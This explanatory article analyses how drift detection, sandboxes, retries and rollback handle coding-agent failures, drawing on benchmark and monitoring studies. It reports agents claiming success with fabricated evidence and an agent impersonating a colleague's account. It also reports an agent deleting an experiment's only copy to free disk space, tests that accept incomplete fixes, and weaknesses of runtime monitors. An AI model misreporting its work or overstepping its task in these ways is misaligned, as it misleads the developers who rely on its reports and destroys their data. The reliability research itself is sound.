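# Drift detection, sandboxing, retries and rollback: which coding-agent failures they catch and which they miss

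## Coding agents and the four mechanisms

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop, using the result of each action to choose the next. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two examples. A developer describes an outcome in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits them, runs commands and reports that the task is done. One request can lead to hundreds of actions, more than most people will check one by one.

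Four standard mechanisms are meant to keep this kind of work reliable. Drift detection checks whether an agent has strayed from its task or performs worse than it used to. A sandbox restricts what the agent can access. Retries repeat a step or task after a failure, and rollback restores files or other state to an earlier point.

### One task through the loop

*Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides, describes the small task of fixing a search program that crashes when the user enters an empty search. The developer starts the agent in the project's directory and types a short request asking it to make empty searches print no results and return 0, keep other searches working as before, and ask before changing the program's command-line interface.

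The harness, the program around the model, determines what happens next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside Codex. The Codex harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the sandbox, the current directory and the developer's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request for an action such as running a shell command. If the reply is a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model only produces text, so nothing changes on disk until the harness acts on that text and the operating system runs the command.

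The slides list the commands that a single prompt might trigger for a request like the empty-search one: a text search for "empty_query", the tests for empty input, a listing of the changed lines, two programs that inspect the code without running it, and then the whole test suite. A test suite is a collection of small programs that each run a piece of the project's code and compare the result with the expected one. Suppose the run after the agent's first edit prints "2 failed, 14 passed". The test program also returns an exit code, which is 0 if every test passed and 1 in this case. The printed output and the exit code both go into the prompt, the model asks for another edit, and every test passes on the next run.

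The turn ends when the model stops calling tools and writes a message instead, such as "Empty searches no longer crash, and all tests pass." In Codex, Bolin explains, that message signals that the loop has ended and control returns to the user. The message doesn't have to come with a test result, and the bare loop stops in the same way whether the message is true or false.

A harness can require more than that, and doing so can improve results considerably. *Coding agent fundamentals* reports an experiment in which the company LangChain changed the harness but kept the same model. The score on a benchmark of command-line tasks rose from 52.8 to 66.5. LangChain had added a map of the environment at startup, detection of repeated commands and a compulsory verification pass, in which the agent had to run its checks before it could declare itself finished. According to the slides, the verification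 pass contributed most. Under the old harness, the agent had written a solution, "re-read its own code, confirmed it looks ok, and stopped".

A score for "an agent" is therefore a score for a model and a harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The guide also distinguishes the trajectory, which is the full ordered record of a run's decisions, actions and results, from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

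*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) formalises this by writing a trajectory as an alternating sequence of states, actions and observations, x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, …, ending in a final state x_T. A task specification has four parts: a goal condition G, a set of invariants I that must keep holding, a set of authorised actions A, and a budget B. In the search example, the goal G is that an empty search prints no results and returns 0. The invariants I include the unchanged behaviour of all other searches, and the authorised actions A exclude interface changes that the developer has not agreed to. Regardless of what the agent reports, it has completed the task if G is true of x_T, and has completed it within the rules if it also kept to A and I throughout.

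The prompt grows with every tool call, so a long run can exceed the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Codex handles this with compaction, which replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a certain length. The model then works from the shorter version, even though the trajectory still contains every step.

### SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench

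Much of the evidence about coding agents comes from two families of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from 12 popular open-source Python projects on GitHub. Users of these projects report bugs or request features in posts called issues, and developers answer with pull requests, which are proposed changes that the project's maintainers can review and merge. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the tests. They then ran those tests with and without the rest of the change, and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

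The model receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. It submits a patch, a file listing the lines to change. The grader applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, along with others (a median of 51) that check whether existing features still work. All the tests must pass. The human fixes edit about 33 lines on average, in codebases that average 438,000 lines. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, but it was given a selection of files and wrote its patch in one go rather than working as an agent.

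SWE-bench has since gained versions for Java and other languages, for issues that contain images, and for longer tasks, which the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists. Two versions come up very often. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 after three software engineers had reviewed each candidate. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks from a wider range of projects. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* gives the same two conditions for success: the new tests pass and the old ones still do.

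Agents now score above 80% on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, but both benchmarks have serious defects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. Engineers found material flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests import a function by a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. It stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of those tasks were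 broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Some of those broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. This problem was the most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks when human reviewers labelled them, and for 4.1% when the automated pipeline did. The tests serve as an acceptance check, which is any test, program or reviewer that decides whether work meets the requirement. A false acceptance occurs when the check accepts wrong work. Because this can happen, a benchmark pass is good evidence that the work passed certain tests but somewhat weaker evidence that it was right.

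Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of jobs. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes it as 89 hand-made tasks, each with a written instruction, an isolated software environment (a container), a test suite and a reference solution. The agent must complete a whole job, such as compiling a program, training a model or configuring a system. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) ran the benchmark's standard agent, which types keystrokes into a live terminal session, with GPT-5.5. The agent solved 21 of the 36 tasks in the study's development set.

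### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who build telephone exchanges, aircraft controls and other systems that must not break developed a vocabulary for breakdowns long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. Many errors never lead to a failure, because the system overwrites the bad state or never uses it.

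Suppose the agent in the search example takes a shortcut and wraps the entire search in code that catches any crash and prints "no results", instead of handling the empty query. The decision to take the shortcut is the fault, and the bad code in the project's files is the error. The failure comes when the agent hands over the patch as finished, because the request said that other searches must behave as before and they no longer do. If the database is unreachable, a search for an existing customer now prints "no results" too. All the tests may well pass, since few test suites cut the database connection halfway through a search. For the search program, the same lines are a new fault, which can lie dormant for months. Avižienis and colleagues describe this kind of chain, in which the failure of one system becomes a fault in the next.

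Wang and colleagues apply the terms fault, error and failure to a recorded run in a simulated company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The fault was the choice to rename an account rather than look Turner up. The error was the belief that the question had reached him. That belief stayed in the agent's state for most of the run before the failure was plain, and such delays are common in long runs.

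An error is detected if some message or signal indicates it, and latent otherwise. Failures divide in the same way into signaled and unsignaled ones. For a coding agent, a silent failure is one that produces no error message or other visible sign when it happens, which is what Avižienis and colleagues mean by "unsignaled". (They reserve "silent" for a system that delivers nothing at all, so the older literature can mislead on this word.)

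Detecting an error means establishing that it exists. Containing it means stopping it from spreading past some boundary, which can work even if nobody has noticed the error. Recovering means returning to a state from which correct service can continue. Avižienis and colleagues measure any such technique by its coverage, the probability that it works given that an error or fault of the relevant class has occurred. Coverage can fall short because the mechanism itself has defects, or because its designers assumed one kind of fault and a different kind occurred. The second problem seems more pressing for coding agents, since the older techniques were developed to handle crashed processes and failing hardware.

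### Where the four mechanisms fit

Drift detection uses a monitor that raises an alarm when it finds drift. The monitor may follow a single run and look for in-run drift, which is a departure from the goal, the plan or useful progress, as when an agent issues the same command over and over. It may instead compare results on the same tasks across weeks or versions to find drift over time. The alarm doesn't fix the problem, so a person or another mechanism has to respond.

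A sandbox contains an agent by enforcing limits on the files, processes, network and credentials it can reach. It acts when a process tries to exceed those limits, for instance by writing outside the project directory. What a sandbox covers depends on its design. Bolin describes the Codex sandbox as covering the harness's own shell tool but not tools from outside servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

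A retry tries to recover from a failure by repeating the failed step. It needs a failure signal, typically an error code, a timeout or a failed test. Retries suit faults that come and go, such as an overloaded server. A fault that reappears under the same conditions needs a different method. Avižienis and colleagues draw this distinction for conventional software.

Rollback is also a form of recovery. It returns a run to a checkpoint, or saved state. A person or the harness must first decide to restore that state, and needs some basis for the decision. The decision path in *Rollback & Reversibility*, a guide to working with agents, begins with whether a change failed verification. Depending on the extent of the damage, the developer then restores one file, undoes the last commit (a saved set of changes), or returns everything to an earlier state and investigates by hand.

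The shortcut in the search program was wrong, but it probably would not have triggered any of the four mechanisms. The agent stuck to its task and made steady progress, so a drift monitor was unlikely to flag it. Every edit fell inside the project directory, so the sandbox had nothing to block. The tests returned zero, so there was no failure to prompt a retry or a rollback. The agent's final message reported a fix, but agents sometimes report fixes they have not verified.

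## How failures begin, spread and stay hidden

Drift alarms, retries and rollbacks all depend on some sign that a run has gone wrong, and the sign is most useful while the run can still recover. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies when such a sign appeared and when recovery was no longer possible in more than a thousand failed runs.

The study covers seven models, each run under three harnesses (mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands and Terminus 2), for 21 combinations. It uses the 89 tasks, from a pool of 240 Terminal-Bench tasks, on which every combination produced a run. After a few losses, 1,794 runs remained, of which 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, then two people read the whole trajectory, checked the evidence and settled the final labels.

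The models date from 2025 and include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best combination passed 45% of the tasks and the worst 19%. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports that the best systems now reach 87.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so failure is much rarer than it was. The kinds of failure seem to have changed less. Repeated steps, disobeyed specifications and weak verification were among the most frequent problems in the three newer models that Suvarna and colleagues examined, though two of those models are small and none is among the top scorers.

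### Three timestamps

The annotators marked up to three steps in each failed run. The decisive error, t_err, is the step that in hindsight determined that the run would fail. Lock-in, t_lock, is the point after which they saw no correct recovery, though one may still have been possible. The first visible sign of trouble, t_obs, is absent in some runs.

The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at around step 12 and the first visible sign at around step 16.

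Zhao and colleagues call the interval from t_err to t_lock the fix window, because a correction can still save the run during it. Its median length is one step. The median t_err and median t_lock, 7 and 12, are five steps apart, but the median of a set of differences need not equal the difference between two medians. About 39% of decisive errors left no window, 43.9% left three steps or more, and 239 runs stayed recoverable for over ten steps.

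The interval from lock-in (t_lock) to the error message (t_obs) measures how long a lost run continues to look healthy. It is sometimes negative, because an error message can appear before lock-in, while the agent can still use the warning. More often the message appears after lock-in, so a mechanism that waits for it acts on a run that is already lost. A separate model that read partial runs also rarely flagged the failure before lock-in.

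### A directory change that failed silently

One recorded run shows how long the delay can be. GPT-5, running under Terminus 2, had to build a website inside a Git repository and commit it. Git records successive versions of a project and keeps its records in a hidden directory called ".git". At step 2 the agent ran a command to find that directory and move into the folder containing it. The command printed nothing and left the agent in /app, outside the repository. A successful change of directory normally prints nothing too, so the agent carried on as if it were inside the repository.

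The command suggests how this could happen without an error message. It searched for ".git", took the parent folder of the first result and moved there. If such a search finds nothing, the "parent folder" of the empty result is a single dot, which means the current directory. The command then succeeds without changing directory.

At step 6 the agent tried to create a branch, again saw no output, and started on the site. The annotators marked this step as the point of lock-in. Over the next 16 steps the agent wrote every page in /app and met no errors, because writing web pages to the wrong folder doesn't cause one. At step 23 it tried to stage the files for a commit, and Git reported that the directory was not a repository. This first visible sign came 21 steps after the mistake and 17 after lock-in. Printing the current directory at step 3 would have exposed the problem.

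### How far to trust the timeline

The timeline depends on annotators' judgement about which step was decisive. The annotators agreed closely, but that doesn't establish that the run would have succeeded if the step had gone differently. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an error is decisive if correcting that one action, and letting the rest unfold correctly, would have turned the failure into a success.

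In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) took failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, rebuilt the exact state of the environment after a given step, and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that pass the task's tests estimates V(h_t), the probability of success given the history h_t up to step t. In a failed run, V starts at the agent's usual pass rate for the task and ends at zero. The decisive step is the one where V drops the most.

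They did this for 47 failed runs of the model Qwen3.6-27B, using about 331 continuations per run. The results support the claim that trouble starts early. In the median run, the largest drop in success rate came 28% of the way through, around step 7 of 27. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit. During one task on the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and settled on the wrong class. The number of successful continuations fell from 9 of 32 before that step to 0 of 32 after it.

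The point of no return, after which V stayed demonstrably low, came a median of six steps after the largest drop. This window is longer than the one step in Zhao and colleagues' data, but the two figures are hard to reconcile because the tasks, models and definitions all differ.

In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no clear turning point in about 43% of failed runs. Labels based on reading a transcript were also unreliable. When Shen and colleagues asked four leading models to mark the first mistake in each failed run, only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. A human annotator did not do much better. The team tested 10 of the steps the annotator had marked, and at 5 of them V didn't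 fall at all. "Step 7" is therefore good evidence that runs go wrong early, but it probably doesn't give the exact location in any given run.

### What causes decisive errors

Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors by cause and labeled 57.9% of them epistemic, meaning the agent had access to the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. Another 32.8% were competence failures, where the agent lacked some knowledge or could not carry out a reasonable plan. The environment caused the remaining 9.4%, mostly through external obstacles.

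The most common cause, at 30.7%, was a false premise, where the agent acted on an unchecked assumption about the task or the environment. Gaps in knowledge came next at 24.0%, followed by neglect of an explicit requirement at 14.9%.

Another run, like the directory run, began with a false premise. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at /srv/shared. It put "sudo", a program that runs a command with administrator rights, in front of its command and got the error "sudo: not found". The error meant only that the program was missing, but the agent concluded that it had no permission to create the folder. Its next command created the folder without sudo and then, only if that succeeded, used sudo to add a user group. The same error came back, which was evidence that the folder now existed. The agent instead built a copy under its home directory and set all the access rules there. It then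 checked the rules on the copy and found them correct.

The boundary between epistemic errors and competence is debatable, because an agent that mistakes a missing program for a missing permission could equally be said to lack knowledge about sudo. Still, epistemic errors made up 44% to 80% of failures in each of the 21 combinations, so the pattern doesn't come from one weak model or harness.

### How errors spread

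A false premise can do a lot of damage because later steps are consistent with it. Rahman and colleagues studied how such errors spread in 2,518 runs across software engineering, terminal work and bioinformatics, and had labels for every step in the first two domains. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps immediately after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those immediately after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this gap must come from hard tasks, on which agents make many separate mistakes, but inherited errors also made up a growing share of mistakes as runs went on.

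In 84.1% of the failed runs in these two domains, the final step looked correct on its own.

### What agents do after lock-in

Only 18% of the failed runs in Zhao and colleagues' data stopped soon after lock-in. The others kept going, and the annotators classified each run by what the agent mostly did with its remaining steps.

| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
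|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

An agent wastes the most work when it repairs the wrong problem. It detects that something is broken but misdiagnoses it, then tries one plausible fix after another. Each attempt may look like progress to someone watching the run.

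The last row understates how common fabrication is, because fabrication often accompanies another activity. In 26% of failed runs, the agent reported results or completion with false evidence. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after lock-in, so it appears to be mainly a response to a run that has already failed. It also hides the failure from anyone who relies on the agent's final message.

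### How successful runs recover

In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed runs (72%). The agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, but in failed runs it did so before lock-in only 37% of the time.

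Zhao and colleagues conclude that acting on a signal matters more than having one. That seems right, but timing probably explains part of the gap. In failed runs, the first visible sign often comes after lock-in, when a response no longer counts.

The quality of the feedback also matters. Software engineering agents in Rahman and colleagues' data overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error trace revealed what they had missed. Agents doing terminal work usually noticed that something was wrong but solved the task only 19% of the time. They had less useful feedback for finding a fix and confirming that it worked.

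Recovery also remains difficult for agents trained specifically for it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent in *ReTerm* (2026) recovered from at most 32% of errors in every category except tool misuse.

### Correct code that the agent spoils

Some runs go wrong much later, after the agent has found the right code. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases by comparing 16,758 runs with the reference patch, the fix the project's developers wrote. The runs came from seven models and three harnesses on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and PolyBench Verified, which covers four programming languages.

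The comparison has three stages: whether the agent opened the right files, looked at the right functions, and edited them. At each stage, Kim and colleagues computed recall, the share of the reference patch's files or functions that the agent reached. They assigned each failed run to the first stage where recall fell below one half. In failed runs that passed all three stages, the agent edited the right place but produced a wrong fix. For the five stronger models, these runs made up 65% to 69% of failures on SWE-bench Verified under the SWE-agent harness.

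The seven models together had 914 such failures under that harness. Kim and colleagues classify 39.7% of them as coherence collapse, in which the agent reaches the right code and then loses its progress. They divide coherence collapse into two subtypes.

In confused thrashing (29.1% of the 914), the agent edits the right file at least three times without settling on a fix. In one GPT-5 run, the agent twice changed the date-parsing code in Django, a web framework. Its next two edits failed because the text it tried to replace was no longer there. It finally submitted a change to an unrelated file.

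In the other subtype, near-correct corrupted (10.6%), an intermediate edit reproduces more than half of the reference fix and a later edit overwrites or breaks it. A different Django task needed a condition in front of one line. The model Qwen3-32B made that change at turn 34, and the code with that change passes the full test suite. Fourteen turns later, it attempted the same fix again by replacing a larger block of text, and deleted a neighbouring line that the program needed. Its final patch contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

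Confused thrashing rose from 10.5% of these failures in the shortest quarter of runs to 52.9% in the longest. It is unclear whether longer runs cause thrashing, since thrashing itself makes a run longer. Near-correct corrupted runs stayed at about 10% to 11% in every quarter. This suggests that a filling context window is not the main reason agents spoil good fixes, since such cases would then be more common in longer runs.

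The term "coherence collapse" somewhat overstates how often agents lost a good fix. The rule for classifying runs as confused thrashing counts edits to the right file, whether or not any were correct, so many of these agents may never have had a good fix. Among the 97 near-correct cases, 5 matched the reference fix exactly, 25 nearly and 66 partly. All five exact matches passed the tests, and they are the only runs in which an agent demonstrably destroyed a working solution. On PolyBench Verified, coherence collapse made up 32.3% of the comparable failures, slightly less than the 33.9% in which the agent edited the right place with the wrong logic.

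### Eight classes of failure

The studies above sort failures by cause, by timing or by stage of work. Sorting failures by what goes wrong and what trace it leaves is more useful for comparing the four mechanisms. A single run can belong to several classes. The directory run began with a false belief, and if the agent had stopped at step 22 and announced that the site was ready, the run would also have been a case of wrong work reported as done.

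- Infrastructure error: the model service, network, container or harness breaks down. This usually leaves a crash, a timeout or an error code. Zhao and colleagues' full design called for 5,040 runs, and 1,197 of them ended abnormally or never finished, mainly for such reasons. They left those runs out of their analysis.
- Loop or stall: the agent repeats itself or keeps working without getting any closer to the goal. The repetition is visible in the trajectory even when no command fails.
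- Damage outside the task: the agent deletes or changes something that the task gave it no reason to touch. In a run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved.
- Corrupted workspace: the agent breaks the files it is working on or overwrites good work, as Qwen3-32B did in the Django run.
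- False belief: the agent acts on something untrue about its task or environment. The commands that follow may all succeed.
- Neglected requirement: the agent ignores or forgets something the request stated. Only a comparison with the request will reveal it.
- Wrong work reported as done: the agent hands over a faulty result as if it were finished. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran GPT-5 five times on each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It submitted a patch every time, and 44% of the patches passed the tests. On 19 of the tasks, all five patches were wrong.
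- Decline between versions: the agent does worse on the same tasks after someone changes the model, the harness or the instructions. This is a form of drift over time, so no single trajectory can show it.

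## Detecting drift while an agent works

In-run drift covers three different problems, and each leaves a different signal in the trajectory.

An agent may depart from its goal, which *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong et al., 2026) describes as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall task. In the paper's example, an agent needs to identify an actress before it can answer a question. Its first search finds her, but it runs three more searches on the same film instead of moving on. Each of those searches looks sensible by itself, so a monitor has to compare the agent's actions with the user's request to detect the drift.

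The agent may instead depart from its plan. Bug-fixing harnesses often prescribe these steps in order: find the faulty code, reproduce the bug, write a patch, then test it. If the agent submits an untested patch, a simple program can detect that the trajectory has no testing step.

An agent may also stop making progress and repeat a command, cycle through the same few actions or spend a long time on one kind of work. Repetition is easy to count, but it doesn't always mean the agent is stuck, because a hard bug may need twenty steps of reading.

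### How LivePlan works

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a system built to detect when an agent departs from its plan or fails to make progress. LivePlan runs on top of SWE-agent, a harness for fixing GitHub issues. A program with fixed rules detects these problems, and a language model gives advice only after the program raises an alarm. Liu and colleagues separate detection from advice because, they argue, a model that has to give advice will tend to find something to correct even in a run that is going well.

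The program keeps two records of the run. One is a graph in which each distinct action or thought is a point and arrows show their order. If the agent repeats an action, the new arrow leads back to that action's existing point. The other is a sequence of phases, which records each action only as navigation, reproduction, patching or validation.

At each step, the agent proposes an action. Before the harness executes it, LivePlan adds it provisionally to both records and checks ten rules, which fall into four groups:

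- Skipped phases: the agent patches before it has located the bug, finishes without a patch, or submits a patch it has not validated.
- Oscillation: the same thought, action or cycle of actions keeps recurring without progress.
- Stagnation: the run stays in one phase for more than seven steps.
- Repetition: the agent returns to something it has already done, such as viewing the same part of a file.

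The limit of seven comes from runs without a monitor. The longest stretch in a single phase averaged 5.64 steps when the agent solved the task and 7.61 when it didn't. Those averages are close, so the limit probably catches many successful runs too.

Skipped phases and oscillation are blocking drifts. The harness discards the proposed action, adds advice to the prompt and has the agent propose another. It does this at most five times in a row so that the monitor can't stall the run. Stagnation and repetition are non-blocking, so the harness lets the action go ahead and adds the advice afterward.

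Each rule has a stock message. If at least five steps have passed since the advisor model last wrote something, LivePlan also calls the advisor and gives it the issue, the recent steps, its previous advice and the stock message. The advisor recommends only the next step, because a long plan could keep the agent on a mistaken course.

For example, in one run on Ansible, a tool for configuring servers, the model DeepSeek-V3 wrote an incomplete patch and then got stuck writing test scripts that would not run. Without a monitor, it gave up at step 55 with the bug unfixed. With LivePlan, the stagnation rule fired at step 22, and the advisor recommended leaving the scripts and inspecting the core logic. The agent then edited the right code and submitted a working patch at step 33.

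### What LivePlan gains over other monitors

Liu and colleagues tested three models on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro and compared LivePlan with three alternatives. The first is a periodic advisor that reviews the run every five steps, whether or not anything looks wrong. The second keeps LivePlan's rules but replaces the advisor model with stock messages. The third, a re-planning method called SAGE, lets the agent finish, gives the whole trajectory to the advisor, and runs the agent again with a new plan.

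| Share of tasks solved | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 21.8% | 13.2% | 52.5% |
| LivePlan | 34.1% | 28.4% | 58.0% |
| Periodic advisor | 28.8% | 26.1% | 54.5% |
| Stock messages only | 25.0% | 18.9% | 54.2% |
| Re-planning (SAGE) | 18.8% | 18.2% | 50.4% |

LivePlan's gains range from 5.5 to 15.2 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified they range from 5.0 to 11.2. The monitor adds an average cost of about $0.08 per task across both benchmarks.

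Two of the three models performed worse with re-planning. In one case, the new plan told the agent to edit a file that did not exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and ended without a patch, though it had solved the same task without re-planning.

The periodic advisor rescued slightly more failed tasks than LivePlan, 99 against 92 across the three models. But with the advisor, the agent also failed 44 tasks that it had solved alone, compared with 11 for LivePlan. In one run, the agent had just opened the faulty code when the advisor wrongly concluded that the agent had not found the bug and recommended more exploring. The advice to write a patch came five steps later, after the agent had decided to stop.

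LivePlan's detection alone doesn't account for all of its gains. The advisor is a stronger model than the agent, and the version with stock messages gained only 1.7 to 5.8 points, so most of the improvement depends on the stronger model's help. Agents' results also vary from run to run. When Liu and colleagues kept only the tasks on which two unmonitored runs had the same outcome, LivePlan's gains shrank to between 3.4 and 9.9 points. Some of the larger gain on the full set of tasks may therefore be luck, although the excluded tasks are also the ones where a little advice could most easily change the outcome.

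Another team found that the ranking of monitors can change with the harness. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested several monitors on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Under mini-SWE-agent, where the agent does everything through shell commands, it solved 34.0% of tasks with a check every five steps and 26.7% with LivePlan. Under Moatless, a harness with 11 named tools, it solved 30.7% with the check and 35.3% with LivePlan. LivePlan probably did worse under mini-SWE-agent because rules have trouble sorting free-form shell commands into phases.

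The same study suggests that no fixed checking interval suits every run. Among tasks that an unmonitored agent had failed, the agent solved 23.9% when checked every 3 steps and 14.2% when checked every 15. Among tasks it had solved unmonitored, success stayed above 88% at every interval, so frequent checks mostly added overhead. The team's monitor, Cadence, first checks after five steps and waits two steps longer each time the run looks healthy. When it discards an action, it returns to checking after five steps. With Cadence, mini-SWE-agent solved 42.3% of tasks, up from 17.0% without a monitor. The gain was only 4.7 points when the agent was GPT-5-mini, a stronger model that finishes in fewer steps.

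### Many drifting runs succeed

A drift alarm alone is weak evidence that a run will fail. Without LivePlan, 86% of runs on SWE-bench Pro and 78% on SWE-bench Verified broke at least one of its rules. The three models solved about half of the Verified tasks on average, so at least 28% of the Verified runs must have broken a rule and still succeeded.

High scores for failure prediction can hide this weakness. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a monitor that flags SWE-agent runs for cycling or staying in the same state. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of failures that raise an alarm), is 0.904, but its alarms are only 1.02 times as likely to be right as random ones. Both figures can hold only if most of the runs fail, since almost any alarm is then right. With a threshold strict enough to avoid all false alarms, the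 monitor catches 11.3% of failures.

Differences in task difficulty inflate scores in a similar way. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two Django tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor could ignore the runs and score every attempt by its task's failure rate. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, would be 0.90 over all twenty runs. Within either task it would be 0.50, the same as chance, because every attempt at a task gets the same score.

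A monitor that decides whether to stop a run must distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task. The monitors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested scored only 0.50 to 0.55 on this comparison early in a run. In their simulations with a fixed token budget, stopping runs early became worthwhile once the score reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The signal improves later in a run and is stronger for weaker agents.

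Training a monitor on one agent's runs may help. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) trains a model on runs of Qwen3.6-27B and lets it stop a run only after an initial stretch, once the noise from the opening steps has lessened. The method also restarts the stopped runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report that it cuts token use by 14.6% to 20.4% while wrongly stopping 5% of runs that would have succeeded. This saving is useful but doesn't amount to reliable failure detection.

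### A monitor that reads partial runs

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a language model could detect a lost run while it was still going. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first part of a trajectory, without the outcome, and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in. The test used 2,659 partial runs cut from 300 failed and 300 successful runs. They gave the monitor only the task's name in one condition and added the task's core requirements in the other.

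When the monitor flagged a partial run as lost, it was right 82% of the time. Its recall was 18.2% with the name alone and 28.8% with the requirements. These percentages are calculated over partial runs, several of which can come from the same trajectory, so they don't measure the share of failed runs that the monitor would eventually catch.

The monitor flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in, and its median lead time was zero, so it mostly confirmed that a run was already lost. It rarely raised false alarms, flagging 2% to 3% of early partial runs from trajectories that later succeeded.

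Adding the requirements helped detect some errors far more than others. Recall for problems in the environment barely changed, from 38% to 42%, because a blocked download or a missing program shows up in the agent's output. Recall rose from 3% to 22% for neglected requirements, which only a comparison with the request can reveal. It rose from 15% to 32% for false premises, but about two-thirds of those partial runs still went unflagged.

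### Goal drift under pressure

Experiments on goal drift usually rely on simulations in which the right action is easy to identify. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a stock portfolio for a fictional fund. The standing instructions set one goal, such as maximising profit. Stakeholders then sent messages pushing for a competing goal, such as cutting emissions, and no investment could serve both.

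The measure of drift at step t is

GD_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (B_goal − B_other) / B_total

where B_goal is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, B_other is the money in stocks that work against it, and B_total is the whole budget. Drift is 0 when all the money serves the goal, 0.5 when the two amounts are equal, and 1 when all of it works against the goal.

GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted under this pressure. The newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, showed almost no drift over 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models a 30-step history in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and had them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the assigned goal.

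In a harder version, the agent's instructions were to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to pursuing profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the first phase and the next ten steps, then a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the other models identified the new goal and invested new money correctly, but failed to sell the stocks they had inherited.

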